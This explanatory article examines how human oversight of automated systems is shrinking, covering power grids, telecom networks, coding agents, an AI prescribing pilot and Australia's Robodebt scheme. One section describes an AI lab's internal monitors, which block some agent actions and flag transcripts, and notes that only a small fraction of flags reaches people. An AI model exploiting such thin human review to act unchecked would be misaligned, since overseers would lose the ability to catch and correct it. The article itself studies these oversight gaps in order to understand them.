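# Declining human oversight of automated systems and the gaps it can leave

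## What is day-to-day oversight, and what is a gap in it?

Human oversight of automated systems is the work of watching machines, checking what they produce and stepping in when something goes wrong. Researchers first studied it in power stations, chemical plants and aircraft cockpits, where automatic controls had taken over tasks that operators used to do by hand. The same questions now come up in payment systems, telephone networks, public agencies and online services. In many of these places, software handles routine cases from start to finish, and people are needed mostly for unusual ones. Psychologists have discussed for more than forty years how people who have little to do in routine cases may be poorly placed to handle the unusual ones.

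A *built system* here means an engineered system that people depend on, such as the power grid. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), a staff guide from the US energy regulator, describes each of North America's four separate grids as "essentially one large machine". Customers use electricity the instant generators produce it, so output at thousands of generators has to match demand at every moment. According to ESIG's *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025), a training document from an association of grid engineers, some of the changes in generator output that keep supply and demand in balance are automatic, and operators initiate others.

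An *automated network* is a set of connected machines or programs that act on one another's outputs without a person approving each step. Offices have these networks too. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) defines process automation as giving a machine at least one task, or at least one link between two tasks. The links are easy to forget, but an agency that keeps a person at every desk can still lose a point of oversight if software now carries a result from one desk to the next and nobody reads it on the way.

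Rule-based automation follows instructions that people wrote in advance, while a learned model gets its behaviour from training on data. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a command line.

### Watching a system while it runs

*Day-to-day oversight* means people watching, checking and correcting a system while it operates. *SA for System Operators*, a guideline from NERC, which writes North America's grid reliability standards, gives a fair picture of good oversight in a grid control room. Operators understand what a problem means for the grid, have the relevant data to hand and review it, consider what harm a correction might do, and can carry it out quickly. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EDPS, the data protection supervisor for the European Union's institutions, defines oversight more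 generally as at least one person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene.

Other human work also helps keep a grid safe. Engineers choose the threshold at which a protective device disconnects a line, testers simulate the loss of the largest generator before new software goes live, and auditors read the logs months later. This work may prevent errors, but it can't stop one that is already happening. EDPS treats oversight during operation as the most consequential kind because an operator can still act before the output takes effect. Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards is cheaper, but the harm may already have happened, and errors outside the sample can go unseen.

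Day-to-day oversight differs from work such as design, testing and auditing in when it happens, not in how much it matters. A flaw that an engineer removes at the design stage never reaches the control room, and EDPS warns organisations against using human reviewers to excuse a defective system. The distinction is useful because an organisation can hire more testers and auditors while its control room loses staff. Human oversight there could then be correctly described as growing or shrinking, depending on which kind is meant.

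### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's role in an automated system come from the debate over weapons. The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by the human's place in that loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires under the supervision of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires without any human input.

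These terms also apply to the grid, with one adjustment. A dispatcher who approves each switching operation is in the loop. A dispatcher who watches software adjust generator output, and can step in, is on the loop. When a protective device cuts off a faulty line in a fraction of a second, the dispatcher is out of the loop and learns of it afterwards. In civilian systems somebody usually does learn of such actions, so "out of the loop" here means that people learn of them only afterwards, not that no people are involved.

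Usage varies. The US Defense Department has its own terms, and its phrase "autonomous weapon system" also covers weapons that a human supervises (Human Rights Watch, 2013). A bigger problem is that the terms describe a person's position relative to the system but not what that person can do. The operator of the US military's C-RAM system, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, holds a veto, but the military analyst Peter W. Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, put the time for using it at half a second. Human Rights Watch considers a weapon effectively out of the loop when supervision is that limited. In *The End of the Loop*, on the Defense Department's use of AI, DiNapoli (2026) acknowledges that the terms are appealing but doubts that people should take comfort from them.

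Half a second is an extreme case, but the same result can occur in an office with no time limit. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but EDPS report that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade it. These advisers were nominally in the loop. EDPS take a better test of oversight from work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, which is whether the person has a means of intervening, the information needed to judge a decision, real authority to change it, and intentions that fit the role.

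### Four functions, each automated to its own degree

Terms like "human in the loop" also imply that a system is either automated as a whole or not at all. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

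The split is useful in a grid control room, where each stage is automated to a different degree. Sensors gather nearly all the measurements. Software does a growing share of the analysis. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the grid operator for most of Texas, describes learned models that improve forecasts and give operators recommendations in real time. The operator still makes the decision in such cases, although the recommendation partly shapes it. Some changes in output are automatic, and others happen on an operator's order.

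Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-step scale for the deciding function. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 4 the software suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries that option out if the person approves. Level 6 gives the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 upwards the software acts first, and the levels differ only in whether anyone is told. Approval in the loop is therefore at about level 5, a veto on the loop is at level 6, and everything higher is out of the loop.

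Two dispatchers might both approve every action. One reads the measurements and works out the options. The other uses a screen on which software has already selected and interpreted the data and ranked three responses. Their approvals look identical in the record, but the second dispatcher has far fewer chances to find a mistake in the earlier steps.

The scheme is good for describing such differences but much less useful for prediction. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether frameworks of this type predict much about human performance in complex workplaces, or give useful guidance to designers of highly automated systems. Nobody can work out how many errors a control room's operators will miss just from knowing that it runs at level 6.

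### Bainbridge's argument

The paper that presents the scheme emphasizes that automation changes human work and does not simply replace it. The classic account of how the work changes is much older. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses chemical plants and flight decks, and begins with the designer. A designer who thinks of operators as slow and unreliable will automate whatever can be specified in advance and leave the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody designed these leftover tasks to form a sensible job, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them. The designer's own mistakes also become part of the machinery.

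Two duties remain: to watch the automation, and to take over when it fails.

Watching an automated system is hard to sustain. Vigilance research going back to 1950 found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore install alarms, but someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. During the North American blackout of August 2003, operators at an Ohio utility took more than 90 minutes to begin to suspect that their alarms had failed, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

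A harder problem is that a person cannot check the software's decisions as they happen, because the software was given the job for deciding faster than a person and taking more into account. The person can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, and it is unclear what to base that on if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

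When a person has to take over from an automated system, an experienced operator can move the process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of the plant fades too, and people acquire it properly only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran a process by hand would sometimes arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Because something has already gone wrong by then, the job also requires more skill than usual.

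Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training. This need can go unnoticed with the first generation of operators, who learned the work by hand before it was automated, but their successors lack that experience.

Bainbridge drew on a modest set of studies and gave no count of failures, so the size of the effect, including how much skill people really lose, remained a question for later evidence. The "impossible task" comes closest to being impossible where the only way to judge a decision is to make it again. A grid operator has an independent check. If the software gets the balance between supply and demand wrong, the frequency of the current drifts, and a frequency meter shows the drift whatever the software has calculated. An official reviewing refused benefit claims has no such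 check, because a wrong refusal looks just like a right one. The EDPS makes a similar point about credit scores and job performance ratings, where reviewers often lack any natural baseline.

Bainbridge also made an exception to her argument for machinery that is simple and cheap to shut down, because it can shut itself down without anyone taking over. The argument applies fully to systems that must keep running, such as an aircraft in flight or a power grid in winter. She cited simulator research in which people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit, and she did not claim that automation makes performance worse overall.

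### What makes a gap

An *oversight gap* is a situation in which a system can make a harmful error that no person is in a position to notice and correct in time. A gap can sit in a system for years without hurting anyone. Lasting harm needs four conditions to hold together:

1. An exception arises, meaning a case that the system's rules or training did not provide for.
2. The system mishandles it.
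3. Nobody notices and acts in time.
4. Nobody can undo the result.

Exceptions differ from outliers, which are cases whose values lie far from the usual range. Record demand on the hottest day of the year is an outlier, but good grid software is built to handle it. A meter wired to the wrong line may report ordinary values and still be an exception, which makes exceptions hard to screen for.

If the system stops or passes the case to a person, the second condition does not hold, which is helpful. The EDPS cautions against assuming that this will happen. Software may register high uncertainty and still continue unless a designer has built in a handover. The third condition has two parts, since the Polish advisers could presumably spot a bad classification and still be unable to change it. On the fourth condition, a bank can refund a wrongly blocked payment the same evening, but restoring power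 later cannot undo the harm caused when a ventilator stopped.

Because the conditions multiply, improving one can help less than expected. For example, a hypothetical payment network makes 1,000,000 decisions a day, of which 0.1% are exceptions, and it gets all the ordinary ones right. After its owner installs much better software, people have less to correct, so they pay less attention and catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

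| | Older software | Better software |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions a day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mishandled by the software | 500 (50%) | 100 (10%) |
| Caught by people | 400 (80%) | 20 (20%) |
| Uncaught errors | 100 | 80 |

The software is five times better and uncaught errors have fallen by a fifth. In general,

uncaught errors = decisions × share that are exceptions × share mishandled × (1 − share caught).

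When the share of errors people catch drops from 80% to 20%, the share they miss quadruples, from 20% to 80%. The software must then make a quarter as many errors to keep the number of uncaught errors the same. If the new version had only halved the number of errors, uncaught errors would have doubled to 200. With the number of errors it actually made, only 20 would have gone uncaught if people had still caught 80%.

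If the owner dismissed every reviewer, the better software would leave 100 uncaught errors, the same number the old software left with reviewers in place, so an accountant could reasonably question whether the reviewers are still needed. The errors that reviewers catch, which are the ones the owner can count, fall from 400 a day to 20. An owner who judged safety by that 95% drop in logged corrections would greatly overestimate the improvement.

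The percentages are made up, and the result depends mostly on whether real reviewers' catch rate would fall as far as from 80% to 20%. The formula also uses daily averages, so it doesn't distinguish a hundred scattered errors from a hundred that happen together, though these are different problems. It leaves out the fourth condition too. Suppose the bank can reverse nine in ten of the uncaught errors under the older software, so that 10 a day do lasting harm. If the better software settles payments faster and the bank can reverse only half of the uncaught errors, the number doing lasting harm rises to 40 a day.

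## Is routine human involvement falling, and how far is it expected to fall?

The owner of a payment network could dismiss its reviewers, keep them or give them other work. Evidence on what real organisations are doing is patchy, and some forecasts predate the measurements.

For *The Future of Human Agency*, Anderson and Rainie (2023) surveyed technology developers, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists for the Pew Research Center and Elon University. They asked whether, by 2035, designers of smart machines, bots and AI systems will let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions that matter to their lives. Of the 540 respondents, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

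Those who expected a loss of control argued that the companies and governments behind the main platforms have little incentive to give individuals more of it. They also said that people like convenience and that most have not used the controls they already have. Some thought the systems were becoming too complex for users, and sometimes even their creators, to intervene in individual decisions. The other side expected regulation, design ethics and digital literacy to catch up, as they believed had happened with earlier technologies. They also thought firms would protect users' control because customers would demand it. Some of them expected more control in some products and less in others.

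Anderson and Rainie describe the exercise as nonscientific. The sample was not random, so the 12-point gap is weak evidence of what experts in general believed. The answers also date from the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. A bigger limitation is that the question concerns individuals' control over decisions that affect them, not day-to-day oversight. A bank's staff might check every credit score while the customers have no say. One respondent, J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University, predicted that people would ask which humans are in control and whether those humans understand the systems they operate.

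### Coding agents: fewer approvals, more interruptions

Some of the most detailed measurements come from software development. Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes and runs code for its users. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

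Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, meaning the stretch of work from when the agent starts to when it stops. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%.

These two trends are compatible. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, and so rarely needs to interrupt. With auto-approval on, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent partway. Experienced users have in effect moved from approving each action (human in the loop) to supervising and intervening when needed (human on the loop). Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign that these users are actively monitoring the agent.

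That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes. Users interrupted 9% of turns, and nothing in that figure shows how many of the other 91% needed a correction. Many interruptions weren't corrections either. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected something, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

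Experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. Anthropic's study covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and was published five months later, so users who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that everyone starts with manual approval by default.

The longest uninterrupted runs also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, before falling back somewhat. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, so most use of the agent still consisted of short exchanges, and the change was concentrated in a small number of very long runs.

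Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Some form of human involvement was present in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex tasks. Possible reasons for the difference are that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Both percentages are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. But customers may also review the finished work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

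### AI-led work and time horizons

In September 2026 Anthropic published broader figures about its own research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people and software oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic's AI model, Claude, led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

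"Leads" here means level 4 on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with no human involvement. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. To place its own work on the scale, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks drawn from July's work records, internal messages and documents into a tree of categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, none of which was 5.

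The 26% figure measures who does the work, not how many of Claude's mistakes people catch. Other figures from the same release come closer to measuring that. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026). The agents made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor screened each action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Other software reviewed completed work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week. Only the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, went to people, according to IT之家. Little of the monitoring therefore reaches a person, though engineers presumably also check what their own agents produce.

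METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes another widely cited measure, the time horizon. Its researchers estimate how long a skilled person needs for each task in a set, mostly software tasks, then calculate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

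METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people would. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean 27 hours of work without supervision. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) also warns that people cannot simply delegate every task shorter than the horizon. A 50% success rate is far too low for work where failures are costly or hard to detect, and some tasks need a success rate above 98% to be worth automating at all.

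The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Work inside companies may also be harder than the test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compared METR-based estimates of the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time with the companies' internal data. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

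Even a perfect measurement of an AI system's time horizon would not show whether anyone was checking its work. The paper *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much companies actually automate, or whether oversight can keep pace. It proposes tracking more direct signs, such as how researchers divide their time.

### Telephone networks and power grids

Telecom operators have had a common scale for several years. TM Forum, an industry association, defines six levels of network autonomy:

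| Level | How the network runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | People operate and maintain it by hand, with some help in monitoring |
| 1–2 | Mostly manual work with some automation |
| 3 | Machines assist with decisions, and people still oversee them |
| 4 | Software makes the decisions in selected scenarios |
| 5 | Software makes the decisions in all scenarios |

The important step for oversight is from Level 3 to Level 4. A TM Forum report hosted by Nokia, the network equipment maker, describes it as a move to "true autonomous decision-making".

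Most operators have not taken that step. ovr.news' *TM Forum Tracks Telco Network Autonomy* (2026) reports that TM Forum placed the industry between Levels 1.5 and 2.1 in May 2026. *Plotting a Course Toward Autonomous Operations* (2025), from the telecom research firm Heavy Reading, cites the association as placing most operators at Levels 1 or 2, while Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* quotes a TM Forum report that places most between Levels 2 and 3. Nobody could calculate a yearly rate of change from these figures.

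Part of the confusion may come from what the levels apply to. TechForge (2026) explains that an operator earns Level 4 for a specific network job, not for the whole network. China Mobile, for example, has automated fault handling in regions with 660 million subscribers. An operator can announce Level 4 for one such job while its staff still run most of the others. An executive at the supplier Blue Planet, quoted in Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today*, rejects this usage and insists that automating a single function doesn't amount to Level 4.

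Operators also plan less automation than talk of autonomous networks suggests. Heavy Reading reports that more than 60% of them intend to reach Level 3 or higher by 2028. Those that stop at Level 3 will still need staff to oversee decisions, though the staff's work will have changed.

Power grids also mix automatic and human control. ERCOT's operators in Texas get advice from machine-learning models but still make the decisions, so the arrangement resembles Level 3 on the telecom scale. This describes the current division of work, but it isn't evidence that grid operators make fewer decisions than they did ten years ago.

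### A timetable for withdrawing doctors

In coding, users reduce their oversight gradually and by choice, while a medical pilot in Utah reduces it in planned stages. On 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the system's decisions after it has made them. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample. Utah already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, but Nolla's system starts new treatments.

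The pilot keeps a physician in the loop for only the first 100 patients. After that, physician review comes too late to stop a prescription from being issued. The pilot has no intermediate stage in which a physician monitors the software and can veto its decisions. The main protection after the first 100 patients is that the software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which should keep most mistakes minor.

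A few hundred patients are enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If a physician finds no serious error among *n* patients, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. That limit is 3% for 100 patients and 0.6% for 500, assuming the physician spots every error. A type of exception that occurs once in 1,000 patients has about a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. Whether the weekly sample would find it later depends on the size of the sample.

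### What pushes people out, and what keeps them in

The number of decisions alone can make it impractical to keep a person in the loop. If someone took ten seconds to judge each of the billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August, that would take about 2.8 million hours, or more than 17,000 people working full time for a month. Telecom networks have similarly outgrown the number of people available to run them, according to TechForge. TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence*, which covers a report from the mobile industry's research arm, also cites rising complexity and pressure on costs.

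An agent that works several times faster than a person loses much of that advantage if it has to wait for approval at every step, and people who approve hundreds of steps may stop reading them.

Competition can decrease or increase human involvement. Anthropic expects its figures on AI-led research to shift if AI companies coordinate on slowing development, which suggests that the figures partly reflect competition between those companies. Some of Anderson and Rainie's respondents expected competition to give people more control, because firms will offer it to keep their customers. This argument is most convincing when the people affected are also the customers. The unemployed people whom Polish job centres sorted by algorithm, for example, could not switch to another provider.

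These pressures do not make the outcome inevitable. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, regardless of its capabilities. Anthropic's data fit this view. The longest runs lengthened smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, so users' habits and product design probably played a part. The same finding implies that human involvement could fall further even if models stopped improving, because users were not yet giving agents as much freedom as the agents could handle.

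Several things slow the decline in human involvement. Code is relatively easy to test, but in law, medicine or finance a person may need as much expertise to check an answer as to produce it, and Anthropic expects trust to build more slowly there. Regulators can set conditions, as Utah did, and some laws require human oversight. A company that would have to pay for a wrong prescription or a long outage has a reason to keep someone who can stop the system. But it may be tempted to keep that person mainly as someone to blame, which would leave little oversight.

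Users also want a way to step in, and the rising interruption rate suggests that they use it. Anthropic therefore favours rules that ensure people can monitor agents and intervene, rather than rules that make them approve every action. The company sells these agents, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but its data show that many experienced users stop approving individual actions when they have the choice.

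### Where the human work goes

Anthropic's staff needed to intervene less often as Claude Code improved. From August to December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell by nearly 40%, from 5.4 to 3.3. But METR cautions that an AI system needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. At Anthropic, the total effort per session would have risen if the average intervention took more than 64% longer than before.

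The user's work changes as well. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches, while requests for approval made up only 11%. A user who once approved small steps now spends more time choosing between plans, clarifying vague instructions and supplying missing information. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments, and a user who relies on its questions will miss the problems it fails to detect.

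People can also handle a smaller share of the work and still have more to do. If their share of cases falls from 20% to 10% while the number of cases triples, they handle 50% more cases. Use of coding agents is growing fast enough that this could happen. The share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity more than doubled after late 2025, and Claude Code's users came to spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a later usage report from Anthropic.

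For now, much of the work left to people calls for judgement. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the models in METR's November update still fell short of people on open-ended tasks of this kind. This fits the pattern Bainbridge described, in which designers automate what they can specify and leave the rest to people.

That pattern depends on difficult cases reaching a person. In coding they often do, because the user is there and wants the result. In Utah, much of the physician's routine work is meant to disappear. After the 500th patient, someone whose rash looks like acne but isn't will reach a physician only if the software detects that the case is unusual, the case falls in that week's sample, or the patient decides to see a doctor anyway.

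## Why does automation mishandle unusual cases?

Prescribing software has difficulty with a rash that only looks like acne because everything the software checks may look typical of acne. Automation can respond only to differences that its rules or training pick up, and people largely determine which differences those are before the case arrives.

### How a rule goes wrong

A written rule pairs a condition with an action, but some cases have features that the rule's author never imagined. For example, someone with only one name cannot correctly fill in a form that requires both a first name and a surname.

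In other cases, every condition is familiar and only the combination is new. A bank might block large payments made from a new phone in a foreign country, because thieves often make such payments. The same rule would block a traveller who replaces a stolen phone and then pays a large hospital bill abroad. People who write the rules cannot check every combination by hand, since 20 yes-or-no conditions can combine in more than a million ways.

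Programs also need an instruction for cases that match none of the listed conditions or have missing data. This default can stop the process, pass the case to a person or let the process continue. If the process continues, the software treats an unknown case as a normal one. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which recovered supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, had such a default. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the software filled gaps in a person's income record with an average calculated from tax data.

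A rule that was correct when written can also become wrong later. Another Australian system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, penalises jobseekers who repeatedly miss appointments and other required tasks. Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel a person's payments after persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. An amendment then made this discretionary, so officials had to consider the person's circumstances first, but the agencies did not update the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people had their payments cancelled automatically, and that the agencies' quality checks missed the error. The software would still have passed a test against its original specification, because only the law had changed. Officials paused these cancellations in July 2024, but another 45 people then lost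 payments under a different section of the same act, which officials did not pause until September.

### Loud and silent failures

An automated system can fail loudly, by stopping or reporting an error, or silently, by producing a plausible wrong answer and carrying on. A form that rejects applicants with only one name fails loudly, because the applicant is stuck and will probably complain. If a clerk gets round the problem by typing the name twice, the form goes through, but the applicant's record doesn't match their passport, and nobody finds out until a later check compares the two.

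When an automated system fails on an unusual case, it may stop and alert staff, or it may give a wrong answer without warning. Stopping is a nuisance, but it forces someone to deal with the case, whereas unnoticed errors can accumulate for years. Designers partly choose between these outcomes when they write the default branch, the code that handles cases no other rule covers. Cost gives them a reason to let the system carry on, because every stopped case takes up staff time, while a plausible wrong answer costs the organisation nothing on the day.

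An agency may miss an error that is obvious to the person it affects. A false debt looks like any other debt in the agency's records, but the person who receives the letter may know at once that it is wrong. Whether the agency learns of the mistake then depends on how easily that person can reach someone who will listen.

### How much a clean record can prove

Even a check of many cases can miss rare errors. If a reviewer checks 3,000 cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.1% at 95% confidence, or about 1,000 errors in a million decisions. This limit comes from the rule of three, the same 3/*n* calculation that applied to Utah's prescribing pilot.

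The rule comes from asking how high the error rate could be before a clean run became implausible. If each case goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance that *n* cases in a row all go right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

With an error rate of 0.1%, about one in twenty batches of 3,000 cases would contain no errors. The 0.1% is only an upper limit, so the true rate could be far lower. But to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the reviewer would need about three million cases without an error.

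The calculation assumes that cases are independent, that future cases come from the same mix as the test cases, and that the reviewer recognises every error. Silent failures make it less likely that the reviewer will recognise every error, and a change in the law or in who applies can change the mix of cases.

The Good–Turing method estimates how often entirely new kinds of case will turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. It divides the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the total number of past cases. If 50 kinds have appeared exactly once among 10,000 cases, the chance that the next case is of a new kind is about 0.5%.

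Any of the 10,000 cases could have arrived last, and it would then have been of a new kind only if no other case shared its kind. This is true of 50 of the 10,000 cases. At that rate, about 50 of the next 10,000 cases would be of kinds absent from the first 10,000.

This estimate also assumes independent cases from an unchanging mix, and it depends on how finely people sort cases into kinds. If an agency files salaried staff and casual workers together as "employed", the first casual worker won't count as a new kind of case. A new kind of case also may not cause a problem, since a general rule may handle it well. Good–Turing therefore estimates how often new kinds of case will appear, whether or not they lead to errors, while the rule of three puts an upper limit on the rate of errors of any kind.

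### Robodebt: a default that became the main route

The main account of Robodebt is the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reprints much of its overview. The scheme began with pilots in 2015, as part of a budget package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The government planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years, and later added more years.

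Software compared the income that people had declared to the Department of Human Services while on benefits with the yearly earnings that their employers had reported to the tax office. Where the two differed, the department wrote to the person and asked them to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, did not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights of the employment period. Where the resulting income was too high for the benefit the person had received, the software recorded an overpayment and raised a debt.

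By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. Employers did not have to give the tax office dates more exact than the financial year, so the software could spread a few months' wages over the whole year.

Take someone who earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging over the year puts A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. To see the effect on the debt, suppose that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rates were different and more complicated.)

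| Each fortnight | First half, in work | Second half, on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | No claim | A$50 |
| False overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,850, and the scheme's 10% penalty could raise it to A$6,435. The person had reported everything correctly and owed nothing, and the yearly total of A$26,000 was also correct. Averaging created the false debt by moving A$13,000 from fortnights in which the person claimed nothing to fortnights in which extra income reduced the benefit. If the employer had given exact dates, averaging would have produced no debt in this example.

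For someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, the average is also A$1,000, so the method gives the right answer. Testing it on any number of such people would reveal no error. Steady earners who declared their income correctly would not have entered the process, because their declared total would have matched the employer's. The comparison picked out people who had under-reported their income, but also people who had worked for one part of the year and claimed benefits in another. Averaging was most likely to give a wrong result for the second group.

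The policy scholar Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the Commission, wrote in Austaxpolicy that it in effect assumed earnings were stable all year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year differ. According to ANU Reporter, Whiteford had warned about the problem in 2017, when he could hardly believe that the department was using the method.

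Cases that the averaging rule handled badly were therefore common among the people it applied to. In the pilots, only about 40% of people had contacted the department, so officials could have expected the default branch to handle most cases. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online process, had debts based on averaging. Some had moved house and never received the letter. Others logged on and confirmed the employer's yearly figure because it was correct, with no warning that the software would then average it.

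### The check that Robodebt removed

Before Robodebt, a mismatch in the data only started an inquiry. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, and contacted the person in each case. According to a Parliament of Australia report on the scheme, officers asked the employer for date-specific income data if the discrepancy remained, but the department dropped this requirement in late 2016. In the example above, the employer's records would have shown 13 pay days, all in the first half of the year.

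Under Robodebt, the person had to find that evidence instead, sometimes for work five years earlier. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. The department also went from conducting about 20,000 reviews a year to sending 20,000 letters a week.

Robodebt's problems went beyond programmers failing to consider casual work. Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and stated that the scheme needed no new legislation. Staff also ran a manual version in 2015, using the same yearly figures to raise a debt when someone did not respond. A person applying the averaging rule by hand would have produced the same false debts as the software. The earlier process had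 protected people because an officer asked the employer a question.

The department's records of corrections were a poor guide to the number of errors. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising* reported that the share of debts reduced or eliminated after a person made contact fell from about 16% to about 8%, and attributed the fall to the department's improvements. But these figures leave out people who never made contact and count only the errors that the department accepted. Using averaging to establish debts was unlawful regardless of the correction rate.

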